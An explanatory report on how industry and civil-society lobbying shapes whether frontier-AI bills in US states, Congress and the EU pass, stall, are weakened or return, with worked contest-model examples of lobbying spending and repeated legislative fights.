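# How industry and civil-society lobbying affects whether AI bills pass, stall or return

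## How AI bills become law or fail, and who lobbies over them

Lobbying is the effort by people outside government to influence what lawmakers and officials decide. In AI policy, much of it concerns frontier-AI bills, which place duties on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A typical bill would make these companies publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and some would also make them hire outside auditors. Legislators in several US states, the US Congress and the European Union have worked on such rules since 2021. Some of their bills are now law, often in a milder form than the sponsors first proposed. Others have stalled, meaning that they never became law or did not take effect on time. Sponsors often reintroduce a failed bill, whole or changed, in a later session or inside another bill.

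AI companies, their investors, safety campaigners and unions have all lobbied over these bills, and people on every side credit or blame lobbying for the results. They may be right, but the fact that a bill failed after being lobbied against doesn't prove that lobbying was the cause. Most bills on any subject fail, including those that nobody lobbies against.

### Congress

Only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a federal bill. The bill then normally goes to a committee that specialises in its subject, and many bills get no further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and each committee's chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup. At a markup, committee members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the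 full chamber.

The chair's choice is a veto point, a stage at which one committee, chamber or official can stop a bill. Next, the bill needs a floor vote. In the House, majority-party leaders largely decide which bills get one. In the Senate, a simple majority can pass a bill, but ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block it. A single senator can also slow a bill down by refusing the unanimous consent that the chamber relies on to save time. Both chambers must then agree on an identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber. The Congressional Research Service notes that overrides are rare enough that Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position beforehand.

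Opponents can stop a bill at any one of these points, so its supporters have to win at all of them. Political scientists call this the status-quo advantage. It helps whoever wants no change, so it can work against industry. When technology companies ask Congress for preemption, meaning a federal law that displaces state laws on the same matter, they must get a bill passed, and the defenders of state laws have the easier task.

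A bill can also lose months in the committee system without anyone voting against it. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two members split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The rules for the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the House sent to two committees when it was introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Such delays can happen without lobbying, but they give lobbyists more time and more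 committee chairs to try to persuade.

### A state legislature

State legislatures mostly follow the same pattern, with a governor in the president's place. California, home to many of the largest AI developers, adds a step that can block bills and matters a good deal for AI legislation. After a policy committee approves a bill, an appropriations committee estimates its cost. If the cost reaches a threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly, and between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate), the bill generally goes onto a holding list called the "suspense file". Twice a year the committee goes rapidly through hundreds of these bills and announces which may proceed. The rest fail for the year, and the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, notes that committee chairs typically do not explain in public why they held a particular bill. Outsiders studying influence therefore cannot easily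 tell whether the chair objected to a bill's cost or its content, or was doing somebody a favour.

Most bills need 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 21 in the 40-member Senate, and a bill that passes one house repeats the whole sequence in the other. The governor can then sign it, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. The legislature has 60 days to override a veto and needs two-thirds of each house, according to a chart by the California State Assembly (2021). It almost never does so. A company or campaign group that has lost in both houses therefore has one more chance to stop a bill, and needs to persuade only the governor.

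### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, drafts nearly all new EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers represent national governments, must then approve an identical text, so either can block a proposal. They may read a proposal up to three times, and the first reading has no time limit. More than 85 percent of laws are settled by the start of the second reading, according to the Council of the European Union's *The ordinary legislative procedure*.

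Agreement at that early stage usually depends on trilogues, closed meetings in which small teams from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission bargain over the text. The EU treaties do not mention them. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) traces them to informal contacts in the early 1990s, which the Parliament later wrote into its own rules. The Parliament and the Council must still formally approve any deal, but by then most of the bargaining is over. The European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave, held an inquiry into how much of the process the public can see. The Ombudsman wanted negotiating documents in one easily searched database, but accepted that the institutions might withhold some until the talks had ended. Someone with a contact in the talks can therefore learn which compromise is being discussed while others have only the previous draft.

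No official in this system has a president's veto, but companies can also lobby their own national governments, which sit in the Council. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, describe President Macron of France openly pressing for open-source developers, such as the French company Mistral, to be exempted from the AI Act, the EU's general AI law.

### Five outcomes

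News reports often describe a bill as "killed" or "gutted" without saying what happened to it. A bill is defeated when it loses a vote in the legislature or never gets one, and vetoed when it is rejected after the legislature has passed it. A bill is weakened when its sponsors remove or soften duties before passage to keep it moving, though it still counts as a success in a simple tally of laws passed. A law is delayed when lawmakers, after passing it, push back the date its requirements start to apply. A failed proposal can also return as part of a later bill.

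Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*, a May 2025 survey of the states, describes what happened to bills against discrimination by automated systems in decisions about people's lives, a field related to frontier AI. Bills modelled on Colorado's 2024 law failed in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it. A Texas sponsor overhauled his bill after business groups and free-market advocates objected. The Connecticut Senate passed a bill after its sponsor removed the discrimination rules. In Colorado, the governor and other officials tried and failed to postpone the 2024 law to January 2027.

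Colorado also shows why it matters what a failed bill would have done. The bill that died there in the last hours of the 2025 session would have narrowed the 2024 law, though not enough for technology firms and investors. A tally of "AI bills defeated" would have counted its failure as a loss for regulation, even though it left the stricter law on the books, at least for the time being.

One proposal can go through several of these outcomes. California's SB 1047, a 2024 frontier-AI bill, went through ten major revisions, according to Chun and colleagues, before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Part of it returned the next year as SB 53. Proposals that industry favours also come back. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and eleven months later the Obernolte–Trahan draft included a narrower, three-year version.

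### Why pending federal bills lapse in January 2027

Bills return so often in Washington partly because each Congress lasts only two years. Under the Twentieth Amendment, its members' terms end on 3 January of an odd-numbered year. A bill that has not become law by then expires, as the Library of Congress explained in *Tip of the Congressional Iceberg Redux* (2020). A member who still wants it has to reintroduce it, and it starts over in committee under a new number.

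The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of action on AI bills before the November elections essentially gone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three rival Senate proposals, none scheduled for a vote. Unless Congress passes them in the last weeks of the session, the FRONTIER Act and the other AI bills will have to be reintroduced.

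The bills will return to a different Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That leaves them four short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. President Trump also remained opposed to regulation in September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and about 290 House members. The text may also change. Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, known as floor preemption. Lau and colleagues add that Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December.

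Every unfinished federal bill lapses this way, so a lapse is poor evidence that a strong lobby opposed the bill, and reintroduction by itself is poor evidence that one supported it.

### What lobbying consists of

Direct lobbying means contacting the people who decide what happens to a bill. Lobbyists meet lawmakers and their staff, suggest bills, propose wording, write to committees and urge a governor to sign or veto. Any citizen may do all this, and the California Budget & Policy Center publishes a guide to doing it, but a professional can do it every day of the session.

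Public campaigning tries to influence legislators through voters and the press, using advertisements, open letters and polls. It aims to make a position more popular, or at least to make it more awkward for legislators to vote against it.

Expert advice reaches lawmakers as testimony, technical comments or informal phone calls. It matters in AI policy because a bill's reach can depend on one definition. The strictest duties in the Obernolte–Trahan draft applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Anyone who persuades a sponsor to change such a threshold changes which companies the law covers. Advice may be disinterested, or it may come from an institute funded by a company or by a rival's backers. Both kinds have to be tested the same way, by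 asking who funds the adviser and what the funder stands to gain.

Election spending works earlier than lobbying, by changing who sits in the legislature or what members fear at the next election. In the United States, much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

### Who lobbies, and what they want

AI developers mostly want a single, light set of rules. In 2025, the major AI companies were lobbying in Washington for mild national rules that would override state law, according to a Politico report cited by Pluribus News. Large technology firms, some of which also build frontier models, have lobbied for a single federal standard too. Policy analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) said this lobbying was increasing and that its main complaint was a "patchwork"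 of state laws. Developers' interests differ over open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that releases one cannot recall it, so rules about what users do with a model burden it more than they burden a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

Venture investors fund many start-ups and argue that compliance costs would sink these companies and help China. They were the hardest group to satisfy in Colorado, where the House sponsor said they were still unhappy after months of negotiation. Trade associations such as the Business Software Alliance lobby for many members, which lets a company oppose a bill without being named.

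Some business leaders take a different view. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November 2026 for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules, and government power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. These demands go further than some frontier-AI bills.

On the other side, AI-safety organisations care most about rare but very large harms, such as an AI-assisted biological weapon or a system that escapes its operators' control. Civil-rights and consumer groups care more about harms that people already suffer, such as biased hiring software and misuse of personal data. Unions want protection for workers whom AI monitors or replaces. All of these groups criticised the June 2026 draft, but for different reasons, so a sponsor could address one complaint without resolving another. A safety group said the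 draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates attacked the freeze on state laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Some non-profit groups want less regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress to block state AI laws, and LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI, lobbied over the AI Act. Companies and campaigners also sometimes agree. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. Much of the dispute is over the provisions that bills attach to those requirements, especially preemption of state AI laws.

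### The bills, and the question to ask of them

| Bill | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February to September 2024 | Passed, then vetoed |
| California SB 53 | January to September 2025 | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Law |
| Illinois frontier-safety bill | By September 2026 | Law |
| Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws | May to July 2025 | Rejected by the Senate, 99–1 |
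| Great American AI Act | Draft of 4 June 2026 | Split into smaller bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | In committee; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless passed |
| EU AI Act | Proposed April 2021, in force August 2024 | Law |
| EU Digital Omnibus | In force July 2026 | Law; postponed parts of the AI Act |

Judging whether lobbying affected the outcome in each of these cases requires some idea of what the committee chair, the governor or the Council would have done if fewer lobbyists had approached them, or if those on the other side had been better funded. The fact that a company opposed a bill that failed is not enough to show that lobbying changed the outcome.

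Informed people disagree about why state AI bills fail. Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored the bill that Virginia's governor vetoed, told Pluribus News of "lots of coordinated effort" to block such bills in the states. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance pointed instead to the 2024 election and to officials' fear that moving too fast would do economic harm. If Maldonado is right, some of these bills might have become law had the opposition been weaker, whereas Albright's account implies that many would have failed anyway. The two explanations are hard to separate because lobbyists are among the people who tell governors that regulation will cost their states jobs.

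## Models of two lobbies fighting over one bill

Maldonado and Albright disagree about what governors and legislators would have done if the opponents of AI bills had lobbied less, which nobody can observe. Economists study such questions with contest models, in which rivals spend resources and each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. They can use these models to work out what would follow if money and organisation mattered in a specified way, but not to establish why a particular bill failed.

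### The basic contest

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard version in 1980. Suppose two lobbies are fighting over a frontier-AI bill. The advocates spend y to get it passed, the opponents spend x to stop it, and the bill passes with probability

y / (x + y)

In one model, lobbying over a bill works like a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket. The side that spends more will probably win, but it can still lose.

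How much each side spends depends on its stake, meaning what it gains by winning rather than losing. Call the advocates' stake V_A and the opponents' stake V_I (I for industry). The advocates' expected gain, after costs, is

V_A × y / (x + y) − y

They go on spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to the first term. In calculus, that condition is V_A × x / (x + y)² = 1. The opponents face the mirror image, V_I × y / (x + y)² = 1. Since both left-hand sides equal 1, V_A × x must equal V_I × y, so the two lobbies spend in proportion to their stakes. Putting that ratio back into the raffle formula gives the chance of passage:

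V_A / (V_A + V_I)

Suppose the advocates' stake is 25 and the opponents' is 100, in millions of dollars or any other unit. Like all the numbers in this section, these are illustrations, not estimates for any real bill. The advocates spend 4, the opponents spend 16, and the bill passes with probability 0.20. The advocates could raise that probability to about 0.24 by spending a fifth unit, but the increase would be worth only 0.95 to them, less than the 1 it costs. After subtracting what each side spends, the advocates can expect to gain 1 and the opponents can expect to keep 64 of their 100.

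The model so far assumes that a dollar buys the same influence on either side. This overstates the advocates' chances, because opponents have the status-quo advantage. A crude correction is to count each opposing dollar twice. The chance of passage then becomes 25 / (25 + 200), or 0.11. Spending also falls, to about 2.5 for the advocates and 9.9 for the opponents, because the advocates get less for their money and the opponents can win with less.

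### Many small supporters

The example treats the advocates as one body with one budget. In practice, safer AI would be a diffuse interest, meaning its benefits would be spread over so many people that each has little reason to pay to defend them. Mancur Olson made this argument in 1965. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) summarises it as the claim that voters with a small stake in the result will not organise well enough to compete with an industry that has a large one. Each would rather free ride, enjoying the benefit while somebody else pays.

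In the contest model, splitting the advocates' stake of 25 equally among ten groups that act separately cuts the chance of passage from 0.20 to about 0.02, even though the bill's total value to its supporters is unchanged. A group bears the whole cost of each dollar it spends but receives only a tenth of the benefit, so it stops spending much sooner than a united lobby would. Together, the ten groups spend only about 0.06, the same as a single group with a stake of 2.5.

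Industry can have the same problem. If five companies with stakes of 20 each opposed the bill separately, they would together lobby only as hard as one company with a stake of 20, and a united group of advocates would win with probability 0.56. In this model, organisation matters more than the total amount at stake, which helps explain why companies pay for trade associations and why a single large donor can matter so much to a safety campaign.

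Industry probably has a lobbying advantage on frontier AI bills because few companies are involved. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, since these models cost a great deal to train and very little to run for each extra customer. A handful of companies can agree on a lobbying position more easily than thousands of small firms or millions of citizens. But if the companies disagree, their spending partly cancels out.

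### Persuading an official with evidence

*Persuasion as a contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) gives a reason to use Tullock's raffle formula for a committee chair's decision. In its model, an official starts with some view of which side is right and updates it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. Each lobby spends money on producing evidence. Under certain conditions, the official's chance of siding with one lobby takes the same form as Tullock's raffle, with extra terms for the facts of the case and the official's own leanings. The official takes no bribes but can still end up favouring the lobby that commissioned more studies.

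The model relies heavily on the assumption that the official takes evidence at face value, whoever paid for it. Legislative staff know that lobbyists select their facts, so this may seem naive. In a later paper, *Investing in Influence*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2023) defend the assumption on two grounds. Officials often have to justify a decision from the public record, much as a court does, and they cannot know about all the evidence that nobody presented. The defence is stronger for a technical question that few staff can check, such as what an outside audit would cost, than for a familiar one. To the extent that officials discount paid-for evidence, money matters less than the model implies.

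In the 2023 paper, the lobbies also choose what to ask for. Policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, with one lobby's ideal at each end and the majority's preferred policy in between. Each lobby first picks a position and then spends money arguing for it. Positions further from the majority's preferred policy are harder to promote, so both lobbies have a reason to moderate their demands.

Skaperdas and Vaidya prove that, despite that pull, the two lobbies never choose the same position, and that evenly matched lobbies both ask for everything they want. Only a lobby at a serious disadvantage asks for less than it wants. If the stakes are 25 and 100, as before, the majority's view is halfway along the line, and a dollar buys equally good arguments on either side, then by their formula the opponents demand no bill at all. The advocates move from 1 to 0.875, in effect dropping an eighth of their bill.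 This raises the advocates' chance of winning only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21.

This suggests one reason sponsors soften frontier-AI bills before a vote, though the effect in the model is small. Real sponsors often concede much more, possibly because they have to satisfy several committees and two chambers, while the model has only one official.

Two other features of the persuasion model affect how to read lobbying records. Officials may lean towards one side before hearing any evidence, perhaps because they share its professional background or social circle. Skaperdas and Vaidya treat this leaning as a multiplier on that side's spending, so each of its dollars might count as two. Lobbies can also invest years ahead in think tanks, policy staff and personal connections, which make each later argument cheaper. In their application to a contest between rich and poor over taxes, this long-term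 investment increases the advantage of the rich. A lobby that has already paid for its network may therefore report modest spending on a bill and still be the stronger side.

The two lobbies can keep fighting after a bill passes. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe the Volcker Rule, which was meant to stop banks from trading on their own account and was part of a July 2010 US financial law. After the law passed, financial institutions sent regulators the overwhelming majority of the comments they received. The rule took effect only in July 2015, and the version in force from 2020 runs to 430 pages. A frontier-AI law that leaves the details to an agency would give lobbies a similar second chance to influence the rules.

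### A government that chooses its fights

In both models so far, officials judge a contest between lobbies. *Inside the West Wing* (Langtry, 2024) makes the government one of the contestants. The government wants to pass many laws, and a different interest group opposes it on each. It fights with political capital, meaning anything it can use to win legislators' votes, such as committee seats, ministerial jobs or visits to their districts. The outcome of each fight follows Tullock's formula, applied to the government's political capital and the group's lobbying.

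The government has limited political capital. Suppose the groups' stakes add up to 100 and the government has 25 units to spend. If it cannot make deals, it spreads the 25 units across every fight in proportion to the stakes and, under Langtry's formulas, has an even chance in each.

The result changes if a group can offer the government resources in return for giving up a law the group dislikes. If the government loses more than twice as much from a law's defeat as the group gains, it gives up laws worth 37.5 units to the groups and collects 37.5 units from them. It then has 62.5 units, exactly enough to match the groups' stakes in all the remaining fights. The groups in those fights cannot profit by lobbying, so they spend nothing and the government wins all of them.

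Langtry's example is Obamacare, the US health-care reform. The Obama administration dropped provisions that would have let Americans re-import medicines at lower prices. The drug industry agreed to contribute $80 billion towards wider insurance coverage and paid for advertisements supporting the reform. Leaked emails show that the industry's association was willing to spend $150 million on these advertisements, and that White House officials helped decide their content and placement.

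If AI policy works this way, a bill could fail with hardly any visible lobbying against it. A governor might let a frontier-AI bill die in return for technology companies' help with a budget or a housing bill. The companies' spending would then be recorded under that other bill, if at all. Langtry finds that when some laws would be more harmful to lose than others, the government gives up the ones it minds losing least. Frontier-AI bills would be likely candidates under a governor who thought catastrophic risks were remote.

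The same mechanism could explain why interest groups spend so little on lobbying compared with what government decisions are worth to them, an old puzzle also raised by Tullock. Olson attributes the low spending to free riding. In Langtry's model, no group has a free-rider problem, and spending is low because most groups either make a deal or see that fighting is pointless.

These neat results depend heavily on simplifying assumptions. Langtry does not expect real governments to win every fight they start, and he notes that if both sides moved at the same time, the government would collect less and some lobbying would continue. The model also assumes that each law has only one interest group and that the government sides with the public. Frontier-AI bills have organised lobbies on both sides, and they dispute which of them speaks for the public.

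### Why an AI company might support regulation

These models are harder to apply to AI bills because some AI companies support regulation. Researchers offer several explanations for this support that have little to do with concern for the public interest.

The oldest idea is that regulation can raise rivals' costs. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue will spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million will spend a quarter. The large company may benefit overall, even though it pays too. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to favour the regulated industry's interests over the public's.

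A company that openly asks for protection from competitors will get little sympathy, so it benefits from allies with better motives. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profited from the ban. The R Street Institute applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere and that the alliance need not be cynical, but argues that the resulting rules would still fall hardest on small firms and newcomers. It adds that a company may also support a mild law to avoid a harsher one.

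Bootleggers can also come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, health-care providers, media companies and other groups threatened by AI could lobby a central regulator for protection, such as a rule requiring licensed professionals to review AI output.

The R Street Institute has urged Congress to block state AI laws, so this account comes from a participant in the fight. It also describes a motive, which doesn't show that a company acted on it. The account fits some frontier-AI bills badly. For instance, the Obernolte–Trahan draft sets a revenue threshold for its strictest duties, which would spare the start-ups that a large company supposedly wants to burden. The rivals it wants to burden would have to be other large developers, perhaps those that release open models.

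A model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental tasks, suggests a different reason for companies to support common rules. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everybody. A firm that moves a dollar from speed to safety shares the benefit with the whole world but bears the competitive loss alone. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, because they would suffer the catastrophe whether or not they took part.

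A rule that binds all AI firms would let each one be more careful without falling behind. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation "because common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". That would explain how an executive can warn about AI, ask for regulation and keep investing billions without hypocrisy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model covers the race between firms but not lobbying, so this account of why firms support regulation is an interpretation. The model also doesn't imply that every restriction would reduce the risk. In the model, when few firms are racing, giving each of them more resources can reduce the risk, because they spend part of the increase on safety.

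Firms also need to know whether their rivals are keeping to the rules. In another 2026 model, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), restraint in this model is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do. A company that wanted a slower race would therefore have good reason to ask for disclosure and outside audits.

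The two explanations predict different requests from a company. A company that wants to burden smaller competitors should oppose exemptions for them and prefer rules it already meets. One that wants relief from the race should accept rules that burden it, provided its closest rivals face them too. A company can have both motives, and either could lead it to welcome regulation in a press release, so its proposed amendments would be better evidence of its motives.

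### Rules that help one company at another's expense

The choice of whom to regulate also affects who gains. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist company that adapts it, say for medical screening. Both can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. The main finding is that a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

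An example using the simplest version of their model, with revenue split equally, shows how. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns the developer and the specialist 2 each, and adding safety costs each company the square of the amount it adds. With no regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company makes a profit of 3.

Now the government bars the specialist from selling any product with a safety level below 1.9. The current product already exceeds that minimum, with a level of 2. But the developer can now add no safety at all, because the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist does so because it still earns a profit of 0.19. The developer's profit rises to 3.8, and the product's safety falls to 1.9.

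Requirements on both companies can avoid this. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 1.2 and the final product 2.4, safety rises and each company earns 3.36, more than either did without regulation. Neither would have made the extra effort alone, since the other would have shared the revenue but not the cost. Such rules, which Laufer and colleagues describe as a commitment device, give companies a reason to support regulation of themselves.

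In the model, a developer also has a reason to argue that governments should regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models. People may hold that view for other reasons, and such rules do not backfire in every model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a safety requirement on downstream products does not reduce anyone's investment in safety, and it could raise or lower industry profits. Whether use-only rules benefit model developers therefore depends on details of the market that neither model settles.

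### When a company joins the advocates

A company that backs a bill, whatever its reasons, changes the original contest. If a company with a stake of 50 joins the supporters in the earlier example, where the stakes were 25 and 100, it spends about 11 and the opponents spend about 22, so the chance of passage rises from 0.20 to 0.33.

The advocates then have no reason to spend anything. At that level of spending, another dollar would bring the company exactly one dollar of expected benefit, but it would bring the advocates only 50 cents because their stake is half as large. They do best by letting the company pay, which gives them an expected gain of 8.3, compared with 1 if they fought alone.

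In practice, advocates rarely stop lobbying when a company joins them. One likely reason is that the two don't want quite the same bill. The company may prefer a narrower definition or a longer transition period, and if the advocates left the lobbying to the company, they would also leave it to shape the text. The fact that a bill passed with company support is therefore not enough to show whether the company saved the bill or stripped it of substance.

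### How far to trust the assumptions

All these calculations treat the stakes as known, but nobody knows them for actual bills. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate what a bill would cost them, and people disagree deeply about how much a slightly lower risk of catastrophe is worth. A stake in these models is also the amount a lobby would be willing to pay, which is different from how much it cares. A civil-rights group with two staff members may care intensely about a bill and still count as having a small stake in it.

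Inferring the stakes or the odds from what each side spent can be misleading, because spending depends on both. In the basic contest model, the opponents' spending equals their stake multiplied by the chance of passage and by the chance of failure. For a given stake, it is highest when the fight is even and shrinks when the result is nearly certain.

| Version of the example | Advocates' side spends | Opponents spend | Chance of passage |
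|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate advocate groups | 0.06 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Opposing dollars count double | 2.5 | 9.9 | 0.11 |
| One advocate lobby, one opposing lobby | 4 | 16 | 0.20 |
| A company with a stake of 50 joins the advocates | 11.1 | 22.2 | 0.33 |

From the top row to the bottom, the opponents spend more and the bill becomes more likely to pass, even though every dollar they spend reduces its chances. In the top row, they have almost certainly won and have spent very little. A researcher who compared these four bills might wrongly conclude that lobbying against a bill helps it. Statistical studies of money's effect have to deal with this problem.

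The simple contest also has only two results, passage and failure, while real bills can pass in a weaker form. Langtry treats each provision of a large bill as a separate fight. Skaperdas and Vaidya let the two sides settle on a compromise based on what each could expect from a fight. In their model, each lobby's gain or loss is proportional to the law's strength, so a 0.20 chance of the full bill is worth as much to each side as the certainty of a law one-fifth as strong. A simple count of bills passed would still record that compromise as a win for the advocates. A defeated bill can also come back, so opponents who win one contest may delay it by only a year.

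Money is also an imperfect measure of lobbying effort. Langtry counts as lobbying anything that makes legislators more likely to vote a group's way, including a well-paid second job, a factory moved to a legislator's district or a campaign among local voters. Expertise can also give a group influence. The R Street Institute points out that lawmakers depend on industry to explain complex AI systems, which gives companies a chance to influence legal definitions. A phone call from a trusted engineer might achieve more than a month of advertising and cost almost nothing. Advocates also have cheap resources, such as volunteers and well-known scientists willing to testify.

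The raffle formula is only one possibility, and it implies that a side that spends nothing is certain to lose to an opponent that spends something. Skaperdas and Vaidya show that other assumptions about evidence lead to a formula based on the difference between the two sides' efforts. Under such a formula, a lobby that spends nothing can still have some chance of winning, perhaps because the facts are on its side or the official already agrees with it. The ten disorganised groups would then do better than 0.02, by an amount that depends on what the official believed before the lobbying began. Maldonado and Albright disagree about those initial beliefs.

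## Models of bills that come back

In Tullock's contest, the fight over a bill ends with one decision. In a real legislature, advocates who lose can try again next session, but a bill that passes usually stays in force until somebody repeals it. This difference can improve a bill's chances considerably, depending on how long laws and defeats last.

### The same fight every session

The following example is this report's own illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real bill. It uses the same two lobbies as before, with stakes of 25 for the advocates and 100 for the opponents. A bill that passes becomes permanent law, and a defeated bill comes back unchanged next session. Both lobbies value next session's gains and losses at a fraction d of today's, so with d = 0.9, a gain of 10 next session is worth 9 now.

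Let p be the chance that a bill passes in one session and q = 1 − p the chance that it is defeated. In a one-round contest, each lobby spends its stake multiplied by pq. Its expected gain after lobbying expenses, compared with losing without spending anything, is its stake multiplied by the square of its own chance of winning.

If the bill passes, the advocates gain V_A. If it fails, they still have next session's fight, which is worth d × W_A to them today, where W_A is the value of a fight that is about to begin. Their stake this session is therefore only the difference:

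S_A = V_A − d × W_A

The value of the fight is what they would have after losing plus what they gain by fighting, so W_A = d × W_A + p² × S_A. Solving the two equations together gives

S_A = V_A(1 − d) / (1 − d + dp²)

Passage costs the opponents V_I. Blocking the bill leaves them facing another fight, in which they expect to lose L_I in total, including their lobbying costs. Their stake is S_I = V_I − d × L_I, and L_I = V_I − q² × S_I, which gives

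S_I = V_I(1 − d) / (1 − dq²)

The chance of passage still follows the raffle formula, now with the smaller stakes: p = S_A / (S_A + S_I). Both stakes depend on p, so the three equations have to be solved together. With d = 0.9, the advocates' stake is about 10.0, the opponents' is about 14.6, and the chance of passage is about 0.41 in each session, up from 0.20 in the single contest. The advocates spend about 2.4 a session and the opponents about 3.5. The bill has a 0.79 chance of passing within three sessions.

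The opponents' stake falls by much more than the advocates' because blocking the bill protects them for only one session, while passage lasts. It would make no sense for them to spend 16, as they did in the single contest, when the same bill will be back next year. Overall, they expect to lose about 95 of the 100 at stake, compared with 36 in the single contest. The advocates' expected gain rises from 1 to nearly 17.

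Reintroducing a bill also forces opponents to keep spending money on lobbying. Langtry notes that an interest group defending the status quo does not need to lobby if the government proposes no change, because legislators then have nothing to vote on.

The advocates benefit only if the opponents expect them to return. If a defeated bill has an even chance of coming back, the chance of passage drops to 0.24. So in this model, a sponsor who will obviously try again weakens the opposition before the first vote.

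### Why permanence matters

The advocates lose this advantage if a block is also permanent. If the first defeat leads to a lasting federal preemption law that bars states from passing any such bill, the two sides are back to a single contest, and the chance of passage returns to 0.20. Under floor preemption, states could still reintroduce bills stricter than the federal standard, so the advocates would keep their advantage on those bills.

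The chance is also 0.20 if every result lasts only one session, so that advocates have to win again each year to keep the law. Each side's stake is then a tenth of its original size, so the ratio between them is still one to four. Advocates do better when their wins last longer than their opponents' wins.

| How long results last | Advocates spend per contest | Opponents spend per contest | Chance of passage per contest |
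|---|---|---|---|
| Law permanent, defeat lasts one session | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| Law permanent, defeat lasts three sessions | 4.3 | 8.9 | 0.32 |
| Law permanent, defeat lasts ten sessions | 4.3 | 14.5 | 0.23 |
| Both permanent | 4 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Both last one session | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| Law has an even chance of reopening each session, defeat lasts one session | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.24 |

If a defeat keeps a bill from returning for three sessions, its chance of passing in each contest falls to 0.32, and its advocates get fewer contests. Advocates would also lose most of their advantage if each new law had an even chance, every session, of facing a repeal fight.

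On these numbers, an industry that keeps defeating state bills may still want preemption. Opponents who expect to lose 95 from an endless series of fights would spend heavily to end it, while advocates would lose only about 17 if it ended. In a contest with those stakes that favored neither side, industry would win preemption about 85 percent of the time. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the 2025 moratorium is a reason not to rely heavily on this estimate. The calculation omits the veto points that a preemption bill must clear, and state officials and other groups may defend state laws for reasons unrelated to the advocates' stake in one bill.

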